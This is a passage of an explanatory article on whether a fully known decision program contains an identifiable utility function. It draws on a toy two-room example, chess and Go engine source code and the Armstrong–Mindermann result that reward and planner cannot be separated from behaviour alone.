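# Does a fully known decision algorithm contain a utility function?

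## The question and the parts of a decision-making program

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number representing how much an agent wants that outcome for its own sake. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, combines this function with the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The agent averages the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighting each by its credence in that outcome, and picks the act with the highest average. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity such as pleasure. Many philosophers now use the word more broadly. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that moves an agent to act, including moral commitments and cravings, and need not track the agent's own welfare.

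Suppose somebody has the complete program of a decision-maker, such as a chess engine, a trained neural network or, in imagination, a human brain with every causal step on record. The program stores and computes many numbers. Is one of them in fact the utility, or does that label come from whoever reads the program? Some proposals for giving AI systems human values depend on the answer. One is June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, which starts from a complete causal model of the brain and looks for the decision algorithm that the brain runs. Such a proposal needs a privileged component, meaning a variable that counts as the utility by some criterion that does not presuppose which variable is the goal.

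### A program with two rooms

One example is a program that moves a counter through a small building. From Start, the counter can go Left or Right. Going Left earns 0 points and leads to room A, where the exit earns 10. Going Right earns 4 points and leads to room B, where the exit earns 5. The program discounts later points by multiplying them by 0.9 for each step of delay.

The payments make up the reward function, which gives a number for each single step. From them the program computes a value function, the expected sum of future rewards from a given situation, after discounting. Only the exit remains once the counter is in a room, so V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 5. At Start the program needs a number for each action (the usual symbol is Q), and it gets one by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next room:

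Q(Left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(Right) = 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5

It goes Left, so its policy, the rule that gives an action for each situation, is to go Left at Start and leave through the exit in either room.

Utility belongs to outcomes, and here an outcome is a complete route through the building. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise uses the term for a number u(τ) assigned to each whole trajectory τ. The route through A has utility 9 and the route through B has 8.5. These equal the two Qs because nothing in the building is uncertain. If the program instead has a credence of 0.8 that Left leads to room A and 0.2 that it leads to room B, the possible routes keep their utilities (9 for Left and then A, 4.5 for Left and then B, 8.5 for Right), but Q(Left) falls to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 8.1, and the program goes Right. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language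 Models* (2026), which infers preferences from choices in games, relies on the same distinction between utility and the value of an action. The value of an action can change with the assumptions about planning or about the other player, while the preferences stay fixed.

A program needs a planner to turn rewards into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the planner as a function that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy, and they include all the agent's biases and mistakes in the planner. A planner and a reward function that together produce a given policy are called a decomposition of that policy. The planner described above looks ahead to the exits. With the same rewards, a greedy planner, which considers only the next payment, would compare 0 with 4 and go Right.

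Programs for games such as chess usually cannot search to the end of the game, so they stop early and apply an evaluation function, which estimates how good the position is. If the two-room program stopped searching at the door of each room, it would need stored estimates for A and B. Estimates of 10 for A and 5 for B would reproduce its present behaviour, but an estimate of 9 for A would change it. The table shows this change and the effects of changing other parts one at a time.

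| Change to the program | Q(Left) | Q(Right) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8.5 | Left |
| Credence of only 0.8 that Left leads to A, otherwise B | 8.1 | 8.5 | Right |
| Exit of A pays 9 | 8.1 | 8.5 | Right |
| Search stops at the door, and the evaluation function rates A at 9 | 8.1 | 8.5 | Right |
| Discount of 0.7 | 7 | 7.5 | Right |
| Greedy planner | 0 | 4 | Right |

An observer who sees only the counter turning Right cannot tell which part of the program has changed. Three of the changes even leave the same value, 8.1, inside the program. If the parts are labelled, we can easily call the lower credence a change of belief, the smaller payment a change of preference and the low estimate a misjudgement. The discount is harder to classify, even with labels. A program that discounts at 0.7 might be impatient, which is a fact about its preferences, or short-sighted, which is a fault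 in its planner, and the stored number is 0.7 in both cases.

Schwarz distinguishes derived desires from basic ones. Wanting a hammer in order to hang a picture is a derived desire, because it rests on a belief about what hammers do, while wanting to be rid of a headache is usually basic. Utility in the broad sense covers both kinds, so it depends partly on beliefs. For example, the credence behind the utility of 8.1 for going Left can be recovered from that number and the utilities of the two routes that Left might lead to: (8.1 − 4.5) / (9 − 4.5) = 0.8. Schwarz's intrinsic utility function leaves beliefs out. It assigns numbers only to propositions that settle everything the agent cares about, and any set of credences is compatible with any such function. This is presumably what people are looking for when they ask where the utility is in a program. But the definition is circular as a way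 of finding it, because one has to know what the agent cares about before one can list the propositions.

### Three levels of knowledge

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong separates three things that "knowing an agent" could mean. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy, meaning its full input-output behaviour. White-box knowledge also includes the algorithm's modules, how each works internally, and which ones feed into which. Structured white-box knowledge (Armstrong's own term) adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector", which explain what the modules do or mean. In a commenter's explanation, which Armstrong accepted, white-box knowledge lets you run the source code step by step in a debugger, but with random strings in place of all variable and function names. Structured white-box knowledge also gives you well-chosen names.

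Complete access at one level gives complete knowledge at that level, so the interesting problems lie in getting from one level to the next. Going from black box to white box is hard because many programs share a policy. One version of the two-room program could store the figures 9 and 8.5 and pick the larger, with no record of any payment or room. Another could contain only the instruction "Left" and an instruction to exit. Engineers in system identification, who build models of systems from measurements, face this problem all the time, and Armstrong sums up their practice as "go with what works". Linear regression, for example, is good enough for rough jobs but a stupid way to calibrate a particle detector. Armstrong also thinks a preference for simple programs is very effective at this step.

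People see one another's behaviour and use a theory of mind to tag it. For example, when somebody freezes on a public stage, the audience interprets the freezing as fear.

The developer of a large neural network has every weight and can run every step, which is a kind of white-box knowledge, but nobody has the full set of labelled parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact, and that over the past year it has moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety work. The relabelling argument concerns whether the tags would follow from complete knowledge of the program, not whether anyone will soon have such knowledge.

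### Putting the labels back

Armstrong's diagram of an agent has three modules. Observations feed into "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed into an "action selector" that produces the action. The "beliefs" and "preferences" boxes have the same arrows going in and out, so a reader could swap their labels without contradicting the diagram. If a box doesn't have to meet any conditions to be given a name, the reader could label any of them "Tuna". The size of a module isn't fixed either, so the reader could also divide the same machinery into different boxes.

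Requiring that the arrows match the original diagram rules out "Tuna" and the wilder redrawings, but not the swap. It also allows a worse case, in which "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass information along and the action selector contains the rest of the agent. Favoring simplicity does not rule this case out. Armstrong notes that it is simpler than the sensible version, since nobody has to specify where the boundaries between the modules are.

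A commenter disputed that, arguing that boundaries add little to a program's length and that dividing it into modules shortens it a great deal, because reusable parts replace copied passages. In describing a hockey game, it helps to keep a team's goal separate from its tactics, because then the switch of ends at the start of the second period takes only a small correction. Armstrong answered that the division which shortens the description most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else, and that a division which comes easily to humans, with their theory of mind, might not come easily to another kind of agent. He allowed that it might, and that this was worth finding out empirically. The hockey example shows that including a goal can help keep a description short, but not that the shortest description of any given agent will contain one.

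Armstrong agrees that tags go on for a reason, but says the difficulty is finding a good one. In the two-room program, the map of the building and the reward table can't be swapped, because the map is a list of rooms and the table is a list of numbers. But the payments, the values, the evaluations and the Qs are all numbers, so a reader without the names has to choose among them.

Goals also don't always take the form of a score. *Math for AI safety* describes two views of an agent, one with its goals in a utility function and one with its goals in a probability distribution g over observations. It translates between them with the formula u(τ) = Σ log g(x_t), where x_t is the observation at time t. An observation to which g assigns 0.5 adds about −0.7 to the utility, and one to which g assigns 0.05 adds about −3, so an agent that maximizes u steers towards observations that are probable under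 g. Someone who found g in unlabelled code might reasonably mistake it for the agent's beliefs.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers study behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the beliefs that language models report with the decisions they make. Its formal framework must handle an agent whose preferences depend on a hidden fact through the evidence for that fact. The researchers see no observable difference between this agent and one with beliefs about the fact, and they choose to call the component a belief. The two-room program would present a similar case if there were a lamp at Start and the program went Right whenever the lamp was on. The lamp might lower the program's credence that Left leads to A, or it might lower the reward the program assigns to A's exit. The source code would help here, because one could trace whether the lamp's signal goes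 to the map or the reward table, but only if one already knew which was which.

Armstrong proposes putting more content into the concepts. People expect preferences to change much more slowly than beliefs, so a module that new observations barely change is a better candidate for the preferences. In the two-room program, the reward table would pass this test, but so would the discount and, if nobody rebuilds the building, the map. For humans, Armstrong would add many more conditions, such as that sudden changes of preference accompany personal crises, or that red faces and shouting mean anger. Somebody has to specify these conditions explicitly, because observation alone can provide no more than white-box knowledge. In the optimistic scenario, a few conditions are enough to divide a brain into plausible modules. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that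 even a long list of examples will not separate them.

### Preferences in the onlooker's model

All of this assumes that the preferences are somewhere in the program and only need to be tagged. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* doubted this. The program might have parameters a, b, c and so on, with preferences = f(a, b, c, ...), where f is not part of the algorithm and only outside observers compute it. In that case, the program would contain no preferences to tag.

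Armstrong first replied that f would just be another level of model, a labelled one in the onlookers' heads. Another commenter replied more generally that every model is in some onlooker's head, including the choice of where a black box begins and ends, so this is not a special problem for preferences. The original commenter then asked what would follow if "preferences" corresponded to no subsystem or abstraction useful to the robot's programmer. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way we try to interpret the robot and each other. Armstrong added that the programmer could label the variables, but another labelling might be clearer or more useful for our purposes. Preferences might also turn out to be a "natural" abstraction once somebody had worked out what they naturally are.

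That reply concedes a lot. Every model does belong to some modeller, but a modeller can be wrong. Someone who thinks the two-room program discounts at 0.7 will predict Right and see Left. The objection raises the question of whether a claim about preferences can fail in the same way once the whole program is known, and Armstrong leaves this open. The commenter also noticed that a program can calculate "preferences" and immediately delete them, with no effect on its behaviour. So it isn't enough to find a variable that fits the description. The variable must also affect what the program does.

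Decision theory allows for the onlooker's utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can take utility and probability as basic and derive from them what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive utility and probability from them. On the second approach, a utility function summarizes a preference ordering, so there is no reason to expect it to be stored anywhere. Schwarz likewise holds that if 23 separate factors turned out to drive our motivation through a complicated network, a single utility function would still serve as a model of the whole network.

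Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a stronger version of this objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, whether researchers look inside the system or watch its behaviour. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its goal depends partly on what is in the maze. The two-room program is similar, since its table holds a room's name and the number 10, whatever the room contains. But something inside the mouse ranks yellow above other colours, and that could be a privileged component even if "cheese" is the observer's word for what it tracks.

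*A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about small simulated creatures that seem to act with intention: "the reason for this lies within ourselves, not within the animats". But the paper holds that humans do have goals of their own, because they have the right kind of cause-effect structure, while some of the animats don't even meet the conditions for being causal entities separate from their surroundings. So the view that goals exist only in the onlooker's interpretation could be right about a simple program and wrong about a brain.

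### Four possible answers

Some criterion, applied to the bare program, may pick out exactly one component as the utility. The choice may instead depend on the purpose of the explanation, so that an engineer repairing the program and an opponent trying to predict it could label its parts differently and both be right. Or the choice may be a value judgement, which is close to the view of Armstrong and Mindermann. They prove that a policy alone is compatible with every possible reward function, and they compare this to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They hold that only normative assumptions can close the gap, meaning assumptions about an agent's goals or rationality that nobody can deduce from observing the agent. Finally, some programs may have no utility component, as seems clear for the version of the two-room program that contains only its two instructions. This could be true alongside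 any of the other answers.

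## What the source code of chess and Go engines shows

Chess and Go programs are useful test cases for these answers. Many are open source, so anyone can follow every step, and the programmers have left names and comments explaining what most parts are for. A reader can look for the utility function using these labels, then check how much the answer depended on them.

### How an engine chooses a move

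Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes a design whose main parts survive in later engines. It begins with a program that requires no judgement. Every game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss for White, so the program can score finished games +1, 0 or −1 and work backwards from them. Each earlier position gets the highest score among the positions reachable in one move if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's. Programmers call this procedure minimax, and with enough time it plays perfectly. Shannon estimated that it would have to examine 10¹²⁰ lines of play from the starting position, which would take more than 10⁹⁰ years at a million lines per second.

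That is out of reach, so a usable program needs an evaluation function. Shannon gave an example that adds up White's advantages. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it is:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + further terms

K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count pawns with various weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. A queen is worth nine pawns, and ten extra legal moves are worth one pawn. The piece weights come from ordinary chess advice, and Shannon called 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. The king's weight of 200 is there to include checkmate in the sum, and any number larger than all the other terms together would do.

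The program tries every line up to a fixed depth, applies f to the positions at the end, and runs minimax on the results. Shannon named its parts T₀ to T₉. For example, T₃ lists a bishop's possible moves, T₈ calculates f, and T₉ does the maximizing and minimizing. Someone who had the code and these names but not the paper would have white-box knowledge of the program but very little other information about it.

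### Taking a knight or forcing mate

Suppose material is equal and White has two interesting moves. One wins a knight for nothing but lets Black draw by perpetual check. The other sacrifices a rook, which Black has to take. White then makes a quiet move and checkmates on the third move, whatever Black does.

| How far the program looks | Take the knight | Sacrifice the rook | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
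| One move for each side | +3 | −5 | Knight |
| As far as the mate | +3 | −5 + 200 = +195 | Rook |
| To the end of every line, with exact scores | 0 | +1 | Rook |

At the shallow depth, the program takes the knight and gives up the win. It may falsely believe that White is losing after the sacrifice. Or perhaps counting material is only a shortcut, which the program uses because it has to stop searching somewhere. Or its goal may be to collect pieces rather than to win, with the king counted as a very valuable piece.

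Letting the program search deeper does little to settle whether the piece count is its goal or a stand-in for the result. The program switches to the sacrifice, as it should if the count is a stand-in, and Shannon expected such a machine to give up a queen readily for a mate within its computing limits. But a collector who valued kings at 200 would make the same switch. A better test is to offer the program two mates within its reach, one immediate and one after winning the enemy queen. Shannon's formula scores them 200 and 209, while the exact scores are both +1. Taken literally, the formula is a collector's utility function. We know not to take it literally because Shannon calls checkmate the "ultimate goal" and says that the formula includes it "artificially".

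Later engines keep the two kinds of number separate. In *value.h*, a source file from the chess engine Fruit, a queen is worth 1,000 points and a draw 0. A mate is worth 30,000, minus one point for each half-move (a move by one side) needed to reach it, so a mate on the third move scores 29,995. The collector is a poor description of Fruit because the file also caps evaluations 256 points below the mate score, so that no amount of material can outrank a mate.

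It is harder to tell whether f represents a false belief or a shortcut. Shannon says that the usual chess principles have "a kind of statistical validity", which suggests that f is a rough forecast. But minimax uses only the order of the evaluations. If we cube every evaluation, +3 becomes +27 and −5 becomes −125, and the program plays the same moves. A poster in the forum thread *Statistical interpretation of search and eval scores* similarly argues that an evaluation serves to order positions, and that converting it to a lead in pawns or a chance of winning is only approximate. This also limits what we can learn about a utility function from such a program, because expected utility depends on how far apart the utilities are, and minimax doesn't determine those distances.

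The Chessprogramming wiki describes a 1994 experiment in which Don Beal and Martin Smith had a chess program search ahead as usual but assign random numbers to the positions at the end of the search, so the evaluations carried no information about the positions. According to Gerd Isenberg's summary in *random evaluation perturbation factor*, this program heavily beat one that picked moves at random, and its advantage grew with search depth. Beal and Smith took steps to keep mate scores from favoring the searching program.

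The likely explanation is that the best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few. The best of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.75, and the best of nine averages 0.9. So the search favours positions where the program has many moves and its opponent has few, and such positions are often good. Beal and Smith also added a random number smaller than a pawn to the material count, and this version scored 63% against the material count alone in a five-half-move search. A random number is neither a belief about the game nor a goal, so part of a program can serve as the evaluation function and improve play without being either.

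I would call Shannon's material count a shortcut because he introduces it as a substitute for a calculation that nobody can finish, but that judgment rests on his reason for including it. Shannon also notes that changing the coefficients easily changes the machine's "style", so that large penalties for positional weaknesses produce a positional player. We can't tell from the coefficients alone whether two machines with different coefficients differ in their estimates of what wins games or in their tastes.

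### Changing a fact and changing the goal

Two edits to Shannon's program show the difference between the evaluation and the final score. A set of evaluation weights is called sound here if positions with higher totals tend to lead to better results. The first edit alters a fact about the game by changing T₃ so that bishops move only one square at a time. This makes bishops weaker, so a weight of 3 is too high, but a win still scores +1 and a draw 0.

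The next change restores T₃ and makes stalemate, which is a draw in ordinary chess, a win for the player who forces it. Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Its final score goes from 0 to +1, and the weights need adjusting again, because some endings in which an extra pawn led only to stalemate are now wins.

| Part of the program | Bishops move one square | Stalemate wins |
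|---|---|---|
| List of bishop moves | Changes | Stays |
| Final scores | Stay | Change |
| Sound evaluation weights | Change | Change |

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) made both kinds of edit on a large scale in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate v of the final result, where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch under the normal rules of chess and nine altered sets. Eight of the nine changed the legal moves. For example, one banned castling, and another, Torpedo chess, let pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board. The ninth made stalemate a win.

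Tomašev and colleagues estimated the values of the pieces from 10,000 fast games in each variant and found that they differed between variants. White's score also changed under both kinds of edit. With a draw counted as half a win, White scored 51.8% in normal chess at one second per move, 56.8% in Torpedo chess and 53.0% when stalemate counted as a win. The Dutch Defence, an opening for Black, did worse in both variants than in normal chess. Someone who knew only that the Dutch Defence had become worse could not tell whether a fact or the goal had changed.

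When stalemate counted as a win, 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate. The researchers consider this figure inflated, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate in positions where it could have given mate. The final score explains this, since both endings scored +1 and nothing in the training favoured mate.

So the final score looks like a promising candidate for a privileged component, because it changes only with the goal, whereas the evaluation has to follow both the goal and the facts. However, this comparison depends on judging whether the weights are "sound" by the results of games, which already assumes that the results are what matters. To a collector of pieces, a bishop is worth 3 because it is a bishop, however slowly it moves, and no change in the rules would make that weight unsound.

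The stalemate edit can also be described as changing a belief about the rules, held in the final scores, while the goal stays the same. A player who wants to win, whatever winning consists of, would treat the new rule as information in this way. The program has no separate variable for "winning" that could settle whether the edit changed its goal or its belief, much as nothing in the mouse from the previous section distinguished cheese from yellow things.

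The running program also does not have to contain the dependence that the table shows. If somebody edits T₃, the number 3 stays in T₈ until somebody changes it too. AlphaZero's training adjusts the evaluation to the rules, but once training stops, the network's weights are as fixed as Shannon's.

### Searches that never reach the end

The score for a game's final result has little effect on most individual moves. Shannon calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side requires about a billion evaluations, while a typical game lasts about 40 moves. In the opening, the program therefore stops searching almost every line long before the game would end. Deleting the scores for wins and draws from the code would usually leave its opening moves unchanged. Its play would change only later, when checkmates came within range of the search.

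Modern engines look much further ahead along selected lines but skip many others. According to its official documentation, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, discards more than 90% of the moves it could consider. As a result, it misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

The final score can still shape early moves through the evaluation. In AlphaZero it does so directly, because training pushes v towards the results of finished games. In Stockfish the influence is less direct. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, dropped its hand-written evaluation and relied on neural networks. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the estimates of an earlier version, which used human rules of thumb. Those rules sum up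 what players had learned from winning and losing. This is a good reason to say that the evaluation serves the final score, but most of the evidence is in the program's history and would not appear in a complete record of one search in the opening.

### Draw scores and contempt

Some engines let the user change the score for a draw. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods. Its *Engine parameters* lists a setting called DrawScore. A value of 0 gives the usual scoring, and −1 gives the scoring for Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a loss for White. Suppose White can choose between a quiet line with 8% wins, 90% draws and 2% losses, and a sharp line with 45% wins, 15% draws and 40% losses. Under the usual scoring (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), the quiet line averages 0.06 and the sharp one 0.05. With draws at −1, the averages are −0.84 and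 −0.10, so White should play the sharp line.

This number can still be a utility even though a user can change it. A programmer could also change the payments in the two-room program, and in Armageddon chess the goal itself is different. "Contempt" settings, which make an engine avoid draws against weaker opponents, are a harder case because engines implement them in different ways. Oster (2014), in *Dev Builds » 20140226-1833*, gave Stockfish a "dynamic draw value" to avoid early draws by repetition and gain an edge over weaker players. Lc0 has a setting that simulates a rating advantage over the opponent, which changes the engine's probabilities of winning, drawing and losing.

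For example, suppose White can repeat moves for a certain draw, or play on with a 20% chance of winning, 55% of drawing and 25% of losing. Playing on averages −0.05, so White takes the draw at 0. There are two ways to make White play on:

| Setting | Take the draw | Play on | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scores and probabilities | 0 | −0.05 | Draw |
| A draw scores −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 | Play on |
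| Chances of 30%, 50% and 20% against a weaker opponent | 0 | +0.10 | Play on |

Programmers can get more wins against weak players by lowering the draw score or by raising the estimated chance of winning. If we read the code literally, the first changes a preference and the second changes a belief. But Oster adjusted the value of draws because of a belief about the opponents. The source code shows exactly which number changed, so nothing about the mechanism is hidden, but the number's position in the code doesn't necessarily show whether it represents a preference or a belief.

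VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181014-1833*, added a random +1 or −1 to Stockfish's draw score, which can differ each time the search visits the same position. Without this noise, the search could get stuck on one drawing line when many were available. Nicolet (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240706-1543*, rounded Stockfish's evaluations to steps of 16, because having fewer distinct values lets the search skip more lines, and then added a small random component to them. If the exact draw score were Stockfish's utility for a draw, that utility would change thousands of times in a single search. Treating the noise as part of the planner makes much more sense, but a reader needs to know what the noise is for in order to remove it from the utility.

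### Playing without a final score

A program can play perfectly without scoring any finished game. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. A player can choose moves by writing the size of each pile in binary, one below the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making every count even. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, and taking two matches from the pile of 3 makes every count even. Engineers built a machine that plays Nim perfectly, and a program that does the same needs only this rule, so it could have no entry for winning or losing. One might call even counts its goal, or a means to a goal that only its designers had.

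Chess has no such simple rule, but Ruoss and colleagues came surprisingly close to replacing search with a neural network. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million human games. Stockfish 16 had rated every legal move in every position, about 15 billion moves, and the researchers converted its ratings into win percentages. They divided the percentage scale into 128 bins and trained the network to predict which bin each move belonged in. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected win percentage. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there.

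The trained network has no list of scores for finished games. The percentages it predicts are the obvious candidate for a utility, since the program picks the move with the largest one, but they are copies of estimates by another engine, Stockfish, and this affects how the program plays. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves instead of an ordinary score. Ruoss and colleagues had entered all such cases as 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five received the same value. In one game, a smaller version of the network passed over the quicker mate. More generally, the programs sometimes switched between winning plans and ended up drawing or even losing.

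To fix this, the researchers had Stockfish check the five best moves and choose among them whenever all five scored above 99%. They also made the program score any move that would complete a threefold repetition at 50%, because the network does not receive the history of the game. These repairs put some information about endings back in by hand, but the program was already playing at a high level without them, so it would be hard to argue that they gave a goalless program its first goal.

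To discourage slow wins, Lc0 can instead add a bonus of up to 0.03 for a shorter win or a longer loss when its estimate of the result is extreme enough (above 0.8 by default). AlphaZero had no such incentive, and in the variant where players may capture their own pieces, it sometimes captured its own queen for no reason in a won position. In practice, a speed bonus serves to make sure that the engine finishes won games, though it could also represent a preference for short games.

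Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version to predict only Stockfish's chosen move, without any ratings. In a comparison of small networks, it solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that predicted ratings, though the researchers attribute much of the gap to the amount of training data. The move-only version's inputs and outputs contain no values. The network might still represent a value internally, since researchers have found look-ahead inside a chess network, but finding it would take experiments.

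A network can also play strongly without search and without copying Stockfish. Lc0's own value network outplayed the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues when neither used search. In one position from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a later Lc0 network finds the only drawing move and correctly evaluates the position as drawn. The position is a fortress, in which the weaker side can hold out despite having less material, so a count like Shannon's would get it wrong. "Belief about the result" therefore describes the network's estimate better than it describes Shannon's f. But this also makes two candidates for the utility more distinct: an accurate forecast that the program uses at every move, and a final score that appeared only during training.

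### What the names tell a reader

Stockfish reports its evaluations in pawns and centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), but these units no longer refer to pawns. In the official documentation, +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means that wins and losses are equally likely while a draw is almost certain. These probabilities come from games that Stockfish played against itself. Stockfish's *WDL model*, which describes the calibration, specifies that the 50% figure applies at move 32 under a particular time limit. The developers expect the relationship between evaluations and probabilities to change as engines improve. When Stockfish can force a position that a database of solved endings shows to be won, the display jumps to around 200 and indicates how far away that position is. For example, 199.50 means that the engine can reach it in 25 moves.

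The same score can also be interpreted in different ways. Ruoss and colleagues used a standard formula from Lichess, win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)), which turns 100 centipawns into 59% and a level position into 50%. In Stockfish's own model, a level position is nearly always a draw. Lc0 lets the user choose whether to see the values it uses internally or a more "objective" evaluation with the effect of contempt removed. A reader who treats the displayed score as the engine's utility could therefore be looking at a number that the engine does not use to choose its moves.

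The Go engine KataGo does have a quantity called "utility". In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins, after the second player receives some points as compensation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the utility of finishing x points ahead as the sum of two terms:

u_win(x) = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss

u_score(x) = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / B)

B is the width of the board, usually 19, and c sets how much the margin matters. At the start of every search, KataGo sets x₀ to the final margin that its network predicts. The score term therefore rewards modest improvements on that prediction and gives little extra for huge ones.

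This utility function is odd because it depends on a belief, KataGo's forecast of the score. With c = 0.5, one of the values Wu used, KataGo might have to choose between a certain win by 19.5 points and an even chance of winning by 0.5 or 38.5. Every outcome is a win, so only the score term matters. If the forecast is a level game (x₀ = 0), the score term is 0.25 for the certain win and averages 0.18 for the gamble. If the forecast is a win by 38.5, the figures are −0.25 and −0.18. The outcomes are the same in both cases, but the ranking reverses because the forecast changed. If utility is defined as a number for each outcome, KataGo's utility function changes from one search to the next.

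Wu's reasons for including the margin partly support the view that it is only a means and that winning is the real goal. When one side is far ahead, almost every move wins, so the win term hardly distinguishes between moves, but the score term still supplies useful training data. Removing the score term made KataGo learn less efficiently. But Wu also wanted KataGo to play sharp moves in decided games because people find them useful to study, which is unrelated to KataGo's chances of winning.

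KataGo's current default settings still combine winning and score. The example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, gives a weight of 1.0 to winning or losing, 0.10 to a fixed score term and 0.30 to a score term that changes with the forecast. Users can also set the value of a draw or a game without a result, and can make KataGo vary its play by subtracting a little "utility" from moves it has played in earlier games. *Analysis Engine*, part of KataGo's documentation, describes the "utility" of a move as a combination of its winning chances and score, up to a maximum set by the weights (1.4 with these defaults). The word "utility" therefore refers both to the value of a finished game and to an estimate for a single move. The estimate is a Q in the terms of the two-room program.

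Names like these are evidence of what a programmer had in mind. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer calls utility "the name for what KataGo aims to maximize". This is helpful because a reader of unlabelled code would take a long time to work it out. But replacing the name with a random string would not change any of KataGo's moves, and the name "centipawn" stayed in use even though its meaning changed completely.

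Could a reader manage without the name, by looking for whatever KataGo maximizes? When its search decides which move to examine next, the quantity that it maximizes is larger than the utility:

V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

V is the estimated utility of a move, P is the network's initial probability for it, and a visit is one pass of the search through it. Suppose the search has made 100 visits. A move with V = 0.45, P = 0.3 and 79 visits scores about 0.49. Another with V = 0.30, P = 0.2 and 9 visits scores 0.52, so the search examines that one next, although its estimated utility is lower. The extra term makes the search explore moves it has visited less. "What KataGo maximizes" refers to V only if the reader has already decided that exploration is part of the planner.

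## Proofs that goals, plans and beliefs can be relabelled

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proved that someone labelling the parts of unlabelled code has many options if the labels only have to fit the code's behaviour. The reader can change the goal and adjust the planner to match, move value from the end of a plan to its first step, or change the credences and adjust the utilities. Knowing the program reduces this freedom by different amounts in the three cases.

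### The goal and the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer knows the rules of an agent's environment and the agent's entire policy π, so watching the agent for longer would teach the observer nothing. The observer looks for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the policy:

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that a policy π is compatible with every possible reward function. The proof simply takes a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

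Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three degenerate decompositions, which put nearly everything into one of the two parts. They also show how to reverse any decomposition by flipping the sign of the rewards and having the planner flip it back. For the two-room program, which goes Left at Start because 9 is more than 8.5, the results are:

| Planner | Rewards at Start | Rewards at the exits | Why the program goes Left |
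|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, picks the highest total | Left 0, Right 4 | A 10, B 5 | 9 is more than 8.5 |
| Indifferent (follows the policy whatever the rewards) | 0 for both | 0 for both | The planner ignores rewards |
| Greedy | Left 1, Right 0 | 1 for both | 1 is more than 0 |
| Anti-greedy (picks the lowest immediate reward) | Left −1, Right 0 | −1 for both | −1 is less than 0 |
| Looks ahead, picks the lowest total | Left 0, Right −4 | A −10, B −5 | −9 is less than −8.5 |

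The greedy planner's rewards are 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, so on this reading the agent never makes a mistake. On the anti-greedy reading, it makes the worst possible mistake at every step. The last row's agent hates what the first row's agent likes, but is so bad at avoiding it that the two behave identically.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no preference, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve some other ambiguities. But more environments need not help if the planner can make errors of any kind. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues on regret, the gap between the best result available and the result obtained. Whatever policy a helper follows, some possible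 reward function makes the regret at least half its maximum.

### Shorter descriptions

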